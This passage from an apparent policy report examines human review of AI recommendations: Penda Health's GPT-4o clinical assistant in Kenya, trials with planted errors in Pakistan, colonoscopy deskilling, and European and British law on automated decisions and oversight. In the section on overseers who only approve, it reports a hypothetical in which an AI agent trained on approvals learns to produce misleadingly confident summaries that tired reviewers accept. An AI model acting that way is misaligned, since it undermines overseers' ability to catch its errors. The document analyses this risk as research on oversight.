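Most of the recommendations in the earlier cases were scores, grades or labels, and reviewers often had to guess the reasons for them. A language model writes its advice in sentences, so it can name a likely diagnosis, list the symptoms that support it and suggest what to check next. These reasons could help a clinician catch errors, because a false statement about the patient in the room is fairly easy to notice. They could also hide errors, because a model can generate equally fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis. Researchers have tested written advice in working clinics in Kenya, and have tested advice containing deliberate errors among doctors in Pakistan.

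### A second opinion in the background

Penda Health is a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda tested AI Consult, an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

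An earlier version gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and staff used it in about 60% of visits. The new version ran in the background. Whenever a clinician finished one part of the patient's record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sent the notes so far to the model, which returned a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green meant no concerns, and yellow meant advice that the clinician could open or ignore. Red opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, but they did not have to change their decision.

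Clinicians therefore wrote down their own decision before seeing any advice on it, much as Allegheny's call workers did. A clinician who left a red alert unresolved was overriding it.

### Adjusting the tool and adjusting the advice

The instructions that Penda gave the model with each set of notes covered the diseases common in Kenya, the national treatment guidelines and Penda's own procedures. After staff complained in the first month, Penda changed the instructions so that the model would not ask for tests the clinics could not run. Penda also decided that missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, deserved a red alert. It was more lenient about gaps in the patient's medical history, because early versions raised so many alerts about them that staff would have had to change their way of working drastically.

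This is local adjustment too, but Penda's managers made it in advance for every patient. Without it, a clinician would have to keep rejecting the same impractical suggestion and might start dismissing alerts without reading them. Penda could also fix such problems quickly by rewriting the instructions. Polish counsellors had no similarly quick way to fix their questionnaire when they found that it did not list homelessness. Penda's instructions still had gaps when the study ended, and clinicians asked for more advice on locally available drugs and for the Kenyan guidelines on meningitis and heart attacks.

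Nobody can write the facts about a particular patient into the instructions beforehand. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep any medicine down. Rejecting such an alert is error-catching, because the model failed to account for vomiting that was in the notes. If the clinician had seen the vomiting but not yet recorded it, rejecting the same alert would have been local adjustment.

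### Fewer errors, once staff used it

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows the results for March and April, after staff had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the reductions Korom and colleagues report.

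| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The panel judged that about half of the visits with the tool still involved a treatment error. These judgments were not very reliable, since two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The panel also saw only the notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones. A clinician who listened to a patient's chest but did not write it down would appear to have skipped the examination. Some of the large fall in history-taking errors may therefore reflect better record-keeping. Better record-keeping is a less convincing explanation for the fall in treatment errors, because a prescription appears in the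 notes either way.

The tool did little in the first month. Clinicians who saw the alerts left red ones unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. One cause was that the advice often arrived too late, so Penda rebuilt the software to respond in under three seconds on average. Penda also appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others and showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate then fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% among clinicians who could not see the alerts.

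Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so this pressure probably helped patients. But the ranking counted every unresolved alert as a failure, including those a clinician had good reason to reject. It also gave clinicians a reason to reword their notes until the alert went away, much as Polish counsellors chose answers to produce a particular profile. Any public service that copied the ranking would need to check for both problems.

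### The trial on patient outcomes

A second trial began four days after the first study ended and tracked patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed 9,347 visits (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

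Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with the tool, though the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.13$).

The two results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups of patients were distributed differently across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. In a hypothetical example, the tool lowers the rate of treatment failure from 4% to 3% at one clinic and from 1% to 0.75% at a second. But if 70% of the patients whose clinicians have the tool attend the first clinic, and 70% of the other patients attend the second, the overall failure rate is 2.3% with the tool and 1.9% without it.

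The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, but not a modest improvement. The adjusted estimate allows for a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from the tool during the earlier study, or from colleagues who were using it.

A panel of Kenyan family doctors again rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. But the tool made no detectable difference to whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics, or to the treatment of high blood pressure and malnutrition. The notes may have improved more than the care did. The care may also have improved, but with few patients ill enough for it to affect their outcomes within two weeks, since 98% of those treated without the tool avoided treatment failure.

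The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573, and rejected it in 232. Only 82 alerts were neutral or bad, so clinicians rejected sound advice at least 150 times. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified, so it must often have objected when clinicians followed only part of the advice. The panel members weren't in the room, and some clinicians may have had reasons they didn't record. Still, clinicians at Penda seem to have ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice.

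### Planted errors in Pakistan

The Kenyan trial had too few bad alerts to show much about how well clinicians catch errors. A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested this directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors diagnosed six fictional patients in 75 minutes. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included practice in judging the models' output critically. They could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT alongside their usual reference sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the advice.

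Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which advice the participants had received. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | All advice sound | Advice wrong for three of six patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). These averages include the three patients for whom everyone's advice was sound. If the six cases were equally hard and the planted errors affected only the cases they were in, doctors got about 62% of the diagnoses right when the advice was wrong, about 29 percentage points lower than with sound advice.

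Like most experiments with invented cases, this one tested whether doctors caught errors and did not test local adjustment. The doctors had over 12 minutes for each case, more than twice as long as a Polish profiling interview. The trial shows that a course on the weaknesses of language models does not make doctors reliable at spotting serious mistakes. Because all the doctors took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

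The trial also had no group of doctors working without AI, so the 29-point gap is larger than the harm from bad advice. If these doctors would have diagnosed 76% of the patients correctly on their own, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points, and the rest of the gap came from sound advice helping the other group.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had directly tested whether fluent writing makes clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. It also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice misled radiologists without any persuasive text. The 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, and the suggestions were only standard categories. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% for very experienced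 radiologists and from 80% to 20% for inexperienced ones. Reading a mammogram is a different task from diagnosing a written case, so the two experiments can't show which form of advice is more misleading.

A later trial tested a way to help doctors catch the errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 AI-trained doctors advice from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of the advice's accuracy. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half ($p = 0.016$).

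The trial did not test the two cues separately. If the traffic light produced the effect, then software found the errors and the doctors acted on its warnings. That would be useful, but it would also suggest that other software could take over much of the error-catching, though not the local adjustment.

### Does relying on AI erode the skill to check it?

To catch an AI system's mistakes, a doctor needs to be able to do the work without it. Evidence that AI weakens this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the screen but does not write advice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used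 it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so beginners' mistakes were not the cause.

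Other things changed at the same time, however. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study nearly doubled. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that the adjustment missed. Busier doctors might also have hurried their inspections. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera.

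The results from days when the AI was on also raise doubts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those colonoscopies, no more than before the AI arrived, whereas similar systems have raised detection by about 8 points in randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI. A simpler explanation is that the patients or working conditions had changed, which would lower detection with and without AI.

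Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons other than AI, but their experience also makes it surprising that AI would have eroded their skill so quickly. A lapse in attention seems more likely, and the researchers suggest that doctors may become less motivated and focused when the AI is off. If so, the doctors might recover quickly if they stopped using it.

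Budzyń and colleagues later called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to critics. One of the critical letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), distinguishes automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise one part of a task less because a tool does it reliably, and give more attention to other parts. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this safe only if hospitals maintain the skills staff need when the tool fails. Some evidence also counts against a decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls the results a "reassuring signal".

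The Kenyan clinicians seem to have learned from their tool as well. Among those who could see the alerts, the share of visits in which the first check of any part of the notes produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Those who saw the alerts were avoiding problems before the software flagged them. They may have become better clinicians, or they may just have learned what to write in the notes to avoid alerts. To find out, Penda would have to switch the tool off for a while and have doctors assess the patients independently.

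The difference between Poland and Kenya might come from when the advice arrives. AI Consult commented after the clinician had made a decision, so the clinician kept practising making decisions unaided. The colonoscopy system marks growths while the doctor is still looking for them, which gives the doctor less reason to search. No study has compared the two arrangements.

### Overseers who only approve

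Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more generally in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps and ask a person to approve some of them. The person gets less practice at the task, loses track of what the agent is doing and tires of the requests, so approvals become quicker and less careful. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial automation in 1983, that operators who rarely intervene are least prepared when they have to.

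Mitchell and colleagues add a risk that the machines Bainbridge described did not pose. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that a tired person will approve. This would make its mistakes harder to notice, while its overseers' ability to catch them was also declining.

The paper presents no new data, and some parts of its argument are better supported than others. There is long-standing evidence from other kinds of automation that people lose track of a process when they only monitor it. The paper describes the training loop only as a possibility. The loop would not arise in the same way at Penda, which used a ready-made model and did not train it on clinicians' decisions. The Kenyan clinicians were also far from approving everything.

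Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns information for the user to assess, while an agent acts and the user has to keep up. They recommend that reviewers record their own view first, regularly do the work without AI, and take turns reviewing. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice, although a hospital would have to make sure none reached a patient. They warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results against staff.

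### What stronger models leave for the reviewer

GPT-4o, the model in both Kenyan studies, is much less capable than current models. Better models make fewer mistakes, but this makes the reviewer's job harder in some ways. In Pakistan, half of the advice given to the group with errors was wrong, so a doctor who noticed one mistake had good reason to look for more. If only 1% of the advice were wrong, a clinician who saw 25 patients a day would see about one mistake every four days. By the break-even arithmetic, review would then do more harm than good if the clinician rejected more than a very small share of the sound advice.

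A stronger model's remaining mistakes would probably also be harder to recognise. It is less likely to overlook a note that the patient is vomiting, so the mistakes it does make are more likely to look right to a clinician reading the same notes.

Missing information can also prevent a model from helping. Penda reviewed 12 reports of harm or possible harm to patients during the first study. In three of them, the tool could not have helped because nobody had entered the necessary details or because the patient had left early. A much better model would have done no better with the same notes, unless it had prompted for the missing details.

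AI Consult raised alerts about missing vital signs or examinations. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who listened to an infant's heart and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect. A specialist confirmed the defect. Njeri credited the tool and said that "on any other day" she would have missed the problem and sent the child home. One case proves little, but this is a good example of complementarity, because the model could not hear the infant's heart itself.

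Questions take time, which limits how many a model can usefully ask. Suppose that asking whether a woman is pregnant takes ten seconds and changes the prescription for one woman in 50. Each changed prescription then takes a little over eight minutes of questions. If a ten-second question changes only one prescription in 2,000, each change takes more than five and a half hours. Penda faced this problem when it relaxed the alerts about medical history. A stronger model could ask only when the answer might change its advice for that patient.

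A model's questions are also limited to what the information it has been given suggests. A clinician may notice that a patient seems afraid of the relative who came along, or that the person describing a child's symptoms has not been looking after the child. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji comments on studies of patients who consulted chatbots directly and argues that clinicians still have an advantage when the information is unstructured and incomplete. This advantage may shrink as models get better at interviewing people, but somebody still has to examine the patient.

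Better questions would also make a clinician's contribution harder to measure. Once the clinician types in the answer, the model can use it, and the clinician may have no reason to override the advice. A falling override rate could then mean that clinicians were supplying the facts that made the advice right.

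## What the law asks of the human reviewer

A clinician can question the patient before accepting a language model's advice, but an official who has only the file the software used may have nothing to add to its recommendation. European and British data protection law rarely distinguishes between these two reviewers. Many rules depend on whether a person took a real part in the decision, and few concern what that person knew or could find out. The law therefore tends to do more to support catching errors than adjusting decisions to local circumstances, although two older doctrines of English public law partly make up for this.

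### Scores that count as decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online loan application as one example. Governments and companies may make such decisions only where a contract requires them, the person has explicitly agreed, or a law authorises them and protects the person's rights. The person can then demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

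This right to be heard serves both purposes of review. An applicant whose file includes a stranger's debts can point out the error, and one who started a new job yesterday can add a fact that is not yet in any database. But Green notes that people must ask for the intervention after the decision has harmed them, and that many lack the means or knowledge to do so.

The word "solely" causes a bigger problem because, read literally, it would exempt a decision from Article 22 even if the official clicked "approve" on every recommendation without reading it. Regulators reject that reading. Green quotes guidance from European data protection authorities that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and from Britain's Information Commissioner that rubber-stamping does not take a decision outside Article 22.

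The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had rejected a woman's loan application after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

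If the court had accepted that argument, nobody would have had to explain the score to her. SCHUFA would not have made a decision, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. To prevent this, the court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding. SCHUFA could therefore calculate such scores only under one of the exceptions, such as a national law with proper safeguards.

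On this reasoning, the formal power to reject a score matters little if reviewers almost never use it. Hotline staff in Allegheny County investigated only about two thirds of the families flagged as mandatory, so they probably did not draw strongly on the score in this sense. Polish counsellors, who at first kept more than 99% of profiles, seem more like the banks. But they chose most of the answers behind each profile, and the government that employed them could have explained the software's method, so a court might treat them differently.

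The SCHUFA test concerns how heavily a decision depends on a score, not whether depending on it is a mistake. A bank that ignored a random third of low scores would rely on SCHUFA less, but it would also lend to more people who could not repay.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The new articles mainly restrict automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Otherwise, an authority can leave a significant decision to software if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. The authority must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and give them access to human intervention.

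The safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, apart from a requirement to consider how far the decision came from profiling. Ministers can decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether particular kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement. *Humans in the lead* (2026), from LOTI, the technology office for London's councils, calls for review that is timely, meaningful and competent. The Information Commissioner's Office published draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

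Suppose two councils use the same software to rank applicants for housing. In the first, the ranking takes effect automatically, so applicants have a statutory right to submit new facts and have a person consider them. In the second, a housing officer studies the file and the ranking for twenty minutes before deciding. If that counts as meaningful involvement, Article 22C gives applicants no right to be heard, and the officer may never learn that one of them has just received an eviction notice. The second council probably catches more errors, but the first may be better at adjusting decisions to individual circumstances.

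LOTI notes that many decisions outside Article 22 still come under wider data protection or public-sector rules on review and transparency.

The same Act sets a much lower standard for human involvement in the intelligence services' decisions. These count as automated only if the process gave nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. The rules on automation would apparently not apply if an officer had that opportunity but approved everything unread.

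### The duty to find out

Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older rule still applies when an official signs off an AI recommendation. The rule is named after Tameside, a council near Manchester that had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensives. After a local election in the 1970s, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. The change left little time to select the next year's pupils, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the decision unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original plan.

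The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the education secretary. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq thinks that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the system as well as the case. In the housing example, the officer might ask whether the applicant's circumstances have changed, which could bring in private information. The council should also know whether anyone has tested the software on people staying temporarily with relatives, because no officer could discover a fault in how it handles them from a single file. An authority should find out more about the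 software the more heavily it relies on it.

Courts do not enforce the *Tameside* duty strictly. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the judges held that how far to inquire is mainly the authority's decision. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. In 2019, the Court of Appeal added that having the relevant information matters more when an authority has wider discretion.

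Paul Craig, who wrote a standard textbook on administrative law, questions whether this test is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because information about a tool's reliability may become essential to a rational decision once an authority relies substantially on the tool. Huq's reading is plausible, but an authority could still argue that a quick look at the vendor's accuracy figures was enough, and it might win under the 2014 test.

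Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns councils that a decision may be hard to defend if they cannot explain where the key data came from or how good it was. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) applies public law to two tools for asylum cases. Sales (2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, discusses how far judicial review, the procedure for challenging official decisions in court, is suited to scrutinising AI. One limit is that somebody has to bring a case, and a person who has no right under Article 22C to information about the decision may not know there was a recommendation to challenge.

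### The duty to keep an open mind

English public law protects local adjustment more directly through the rule against fettering discretion. When Parliament gives an authority a choice, the authority must not adopt a policy that allows no exceptions. In the leading case, from 1970, British Oxygen wanted government investment grants for gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, but officials had a policy of refusing grants for any item under £25. The House of Lords accepted the policy only because the officials had remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

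A cut-off on a risk score works much like the £25 limit. A council may normally follow its software's recommendations, but where a statute gives it a choice, it may not order staff to follow every one. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), some local managers in Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. An English authority that banned overrides of a discretionary decision would risk a legal challenge.

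The rule against fettering does not require officials to look for new facts, so it works best with the *Tameside* duty. It also does not help where the law leaves no choice. For example, a benefit officer can't pay someone more than the statutory rate out of sympathy. The rule would probably also allow a council to demand written reasons for every override, as the Polish system did.

### What the EU AI Act requires of an overseer

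The EU's AI Act regulates the software as well as the decision. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers, who develop the systems or put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

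The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, contains five things that an overseer must be in a position to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
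- decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Most of Article 14's requirements help the reviewer catch errors. The power to override the system "in any particular situation" also lets the reviewer adjust a decision to local circumstances, since the reviewer does not have to show that the system malfunctioned. But Article 14 does not require the reviewer to have information that the system lacks, or a way to get it.

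Laws seldom name a psychological tendency, but the Act names automation bias. It requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Automation bias persisted after training among both Skitka's students and the doctors in Pakistan. Awareness may help a little, but the evidence gives no reason to expect much from it.

For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them wrongly accepts 40% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 16% of the false matches, but at least one will reject 19% of the true ones. If the same misleading photograph fools both people, the second check helps much less. This may be why a second crew member made no difference in Skitka's follow-up. The Act lets EU or national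 law drop the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, so it may not apply where a false match could do the most harm.

The provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, share responsibility for these measures. The provider must build measures into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, give them the support they need, and follow the provider's instructions.

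A provider can add a warning or a confidence score, but only the agency can decide how many cases each official handles. If the provider's instructions do not specify how long a proper review takes, the agency may follow them and still give its staff five minutes per case. The provider may not know how long a review takes unless it has watched officials at work.

None of these duties yet applies to high-risk systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in areas such as employment and policing, but the EU passed an amendment postponing them. National Law Review reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

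### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other official papers on how people should oversee government algorithms, and found three approaches. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, including Canada's rules for federal agencies and the papers that defend Allegheny County's tool. The other seven called for "meaningful" human input. None defined that term precisely, but they suggested that reviewers must be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information without depending on the software.

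Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of the three approaches requires. Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Officials who have discretion often use it badly. London police, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists after training. Reviewers also give more weight to whatever the software emphasises, often without noticing, which makes it hard to balance a risk score against other aims.

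Some guidance treats frequent agreement with the software as a sign that review is not meaningful. Green objects that more overrides need not mean better decisions. Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and an agency tells its reviewers to override 100 recommendations to show that their review is meaningful. Even if they find all 50 errors, they must also overturn 50 sound recommendations, so accuracy stays at 95%, and it falls if they miss any errors.

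Green's other main criticism is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and received a written list of concerns about such scores. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use a score that may not change any. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use at all.

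The rules also shift blame from the people who chose a system to the junior staff who operate it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The officers could have investigated properly, but they had not decided to buy the software, which the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

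The human reviewer does not always take the blame. In Kentucky, Albright suggests, the legislature's recommendation may have shielded the judges who followed it. Detroit's officers lacked that protection because their superiors could say that a match was never meant to replace an investigation. Who takes the blame probably depends on whether the institution has publicly endorsed following the recommendation.

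### Evidence before approval

Green proposes institutional oversight as an alternative to banning algorithms or letting them decide without human oversight. Agencies would have to justify a system before using it for high-stakes decisions. An agency would first check whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the system is, as Green believes of police facial recognition. It would then assess how much the decision depends on discretion and how far rigorous tests show that the algorithm deserves trust.

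| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, perhaps with some supervision | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Where people and software would work together, the agency would also need evidence that people can provide the proposed oversight and that decisions improve. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, then with officials, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. The agency would publish its case and need approval from the public or an elected body before using the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments must publish a report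 on each system's uses and effects, and the city council discusses it in public before voting.

Later field evidence only partly supports Green's criticism of reviewers. In the mid-Atlantic bail study by Angelova and colleagues, most judges did worse than the software, and in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice. But in Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial, children suffered less harm when staff had the algorithm's score, and clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya made fewer errors with an AI assistant. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too broad, but nobody can assume that they will do it well in a particular office.

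That conclusion still supports Green's alternative, since both the successes and the failures were discovered only because someone measured them. Dane County, for example, extended its bail score to all eligible defendants in custody before the final results showed no detectable benefit, whereas Green's rule would have required evidence before the extension.

Green's plan for gathering that evidence relies on laboratory experiments with invented cases, which can test whether reviewers catch errors but show very little about local adjustment. A tool that helps staff make better use of a telephone call might fail such a test. An agency could also run a small, closely monitored randomised trial on real cases before the final vote. The trial would expose some people to an unproven system, but so would ordinary adoption, usually without anyone measuring the results.

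Green also recommends rebuilding or abandoning an algorithm that leaves out something essential to the decision. Colorado's tool left out the new allegation by design and still seems to have helped, so such an omission may be acceptable when the reviewer reliably has the missing facts.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to make effective oversight possible. Unlike Green's proposal, it does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch or to seek public approval.

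### Twelve assumptions and some practical measures

The EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, reaches a less sweeping conclusion than Green. Its 2025 paper, which offers advice rather than an interpretation of the law, describes twelve assumptions that can make oversight look safer than it is.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | A self-driving car may need road markings that have worn away |
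| It will pass unusual cases to a person | The software may not detect that a case is unusual |
| It does not influence human judgement | Its output shapes which options people consider |
| Supervision means that a decision is not automated | People may accept an output just because a computer produced it |
| Reviewers have authority to decide | They may fear the consequences of a mistaken override |
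| People and machines work better together | Human bias and slowness may combine with the software's inflexibility |
| Reviewers have the means to override | The screen may reveal a problem too late |
| Explanations improve oversight | A simple explanation can make wrong advice more convincing |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Even trained staff may miss subtle errors |
| Reviewers know what to do | Their employer may never have told them when to intervene |
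| Reviewers are able to do it | People struggle to take over suddenly after long periods of watching |
| Reviewers have the right intentions | Targets may reward speed over accuracy |

The assumption about explanations matters for language models, which can explain almost anything fluently. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients and were less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS is less convincing when it uses Robodebt to illustrate bad intentions. It describes staff who approved debts without proper review because of performance targets, but the online scheme raised many debts without any official reviewing the case.

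When staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone and to supervise it accordingly. This advice resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, but an organisation can apply it without waiting for a court to find that its staff draw strongly on a score.

The other measures are mostly about working conditions, and nearly all of them would have helped in the Polish job centres. Reviewers should have stable contracts, fair pay and healthy hours, and should be able to override the system without fear of punishment. Training should include real examples of the system's failures. When something goes wrong, investigators should look for causes in the procedures, the workload and the design of the screen before blaming the person who missed the error.

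Reviewers also need enough time, which costs money. An office that makes 20,000 decisions a year and adds ten minutes of review to each needs another 3,333 hours, or roughly two full-time staff. Rereading the file for ten minutes might reveal an error in the data. Phoning the applicant could reveal something that was never in the file, so an agency that wants reviewers to adjust for local circumstances has to let them phone applicants.

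The EDPS suggests planting errors to keep reviewers alert when real ones are rare. Airport security already does this by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of luggage and telling screeners immediately whether they spotted them. The method tests whether reviewers catch errors, but planting a private fact about a real applicant's life would be much harder.

Offices with too many decisions to review can check a sample afterwards. If the office with 20,000 decisions checks 200 at random, a fault that affects 200 people has about an 87% chance of appearing in the sample. A fault that affects 20 people has only an 18% chance, and the reviewer still has to recognise it. The EDPS therefore recommends checking more of the high-risk or uncertain cases and making sure the sample covers different groups of people. Sampling can lead to repairs that protect later applicants, but people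 whose files nobody checked still need another way to get a wrong decision changed.
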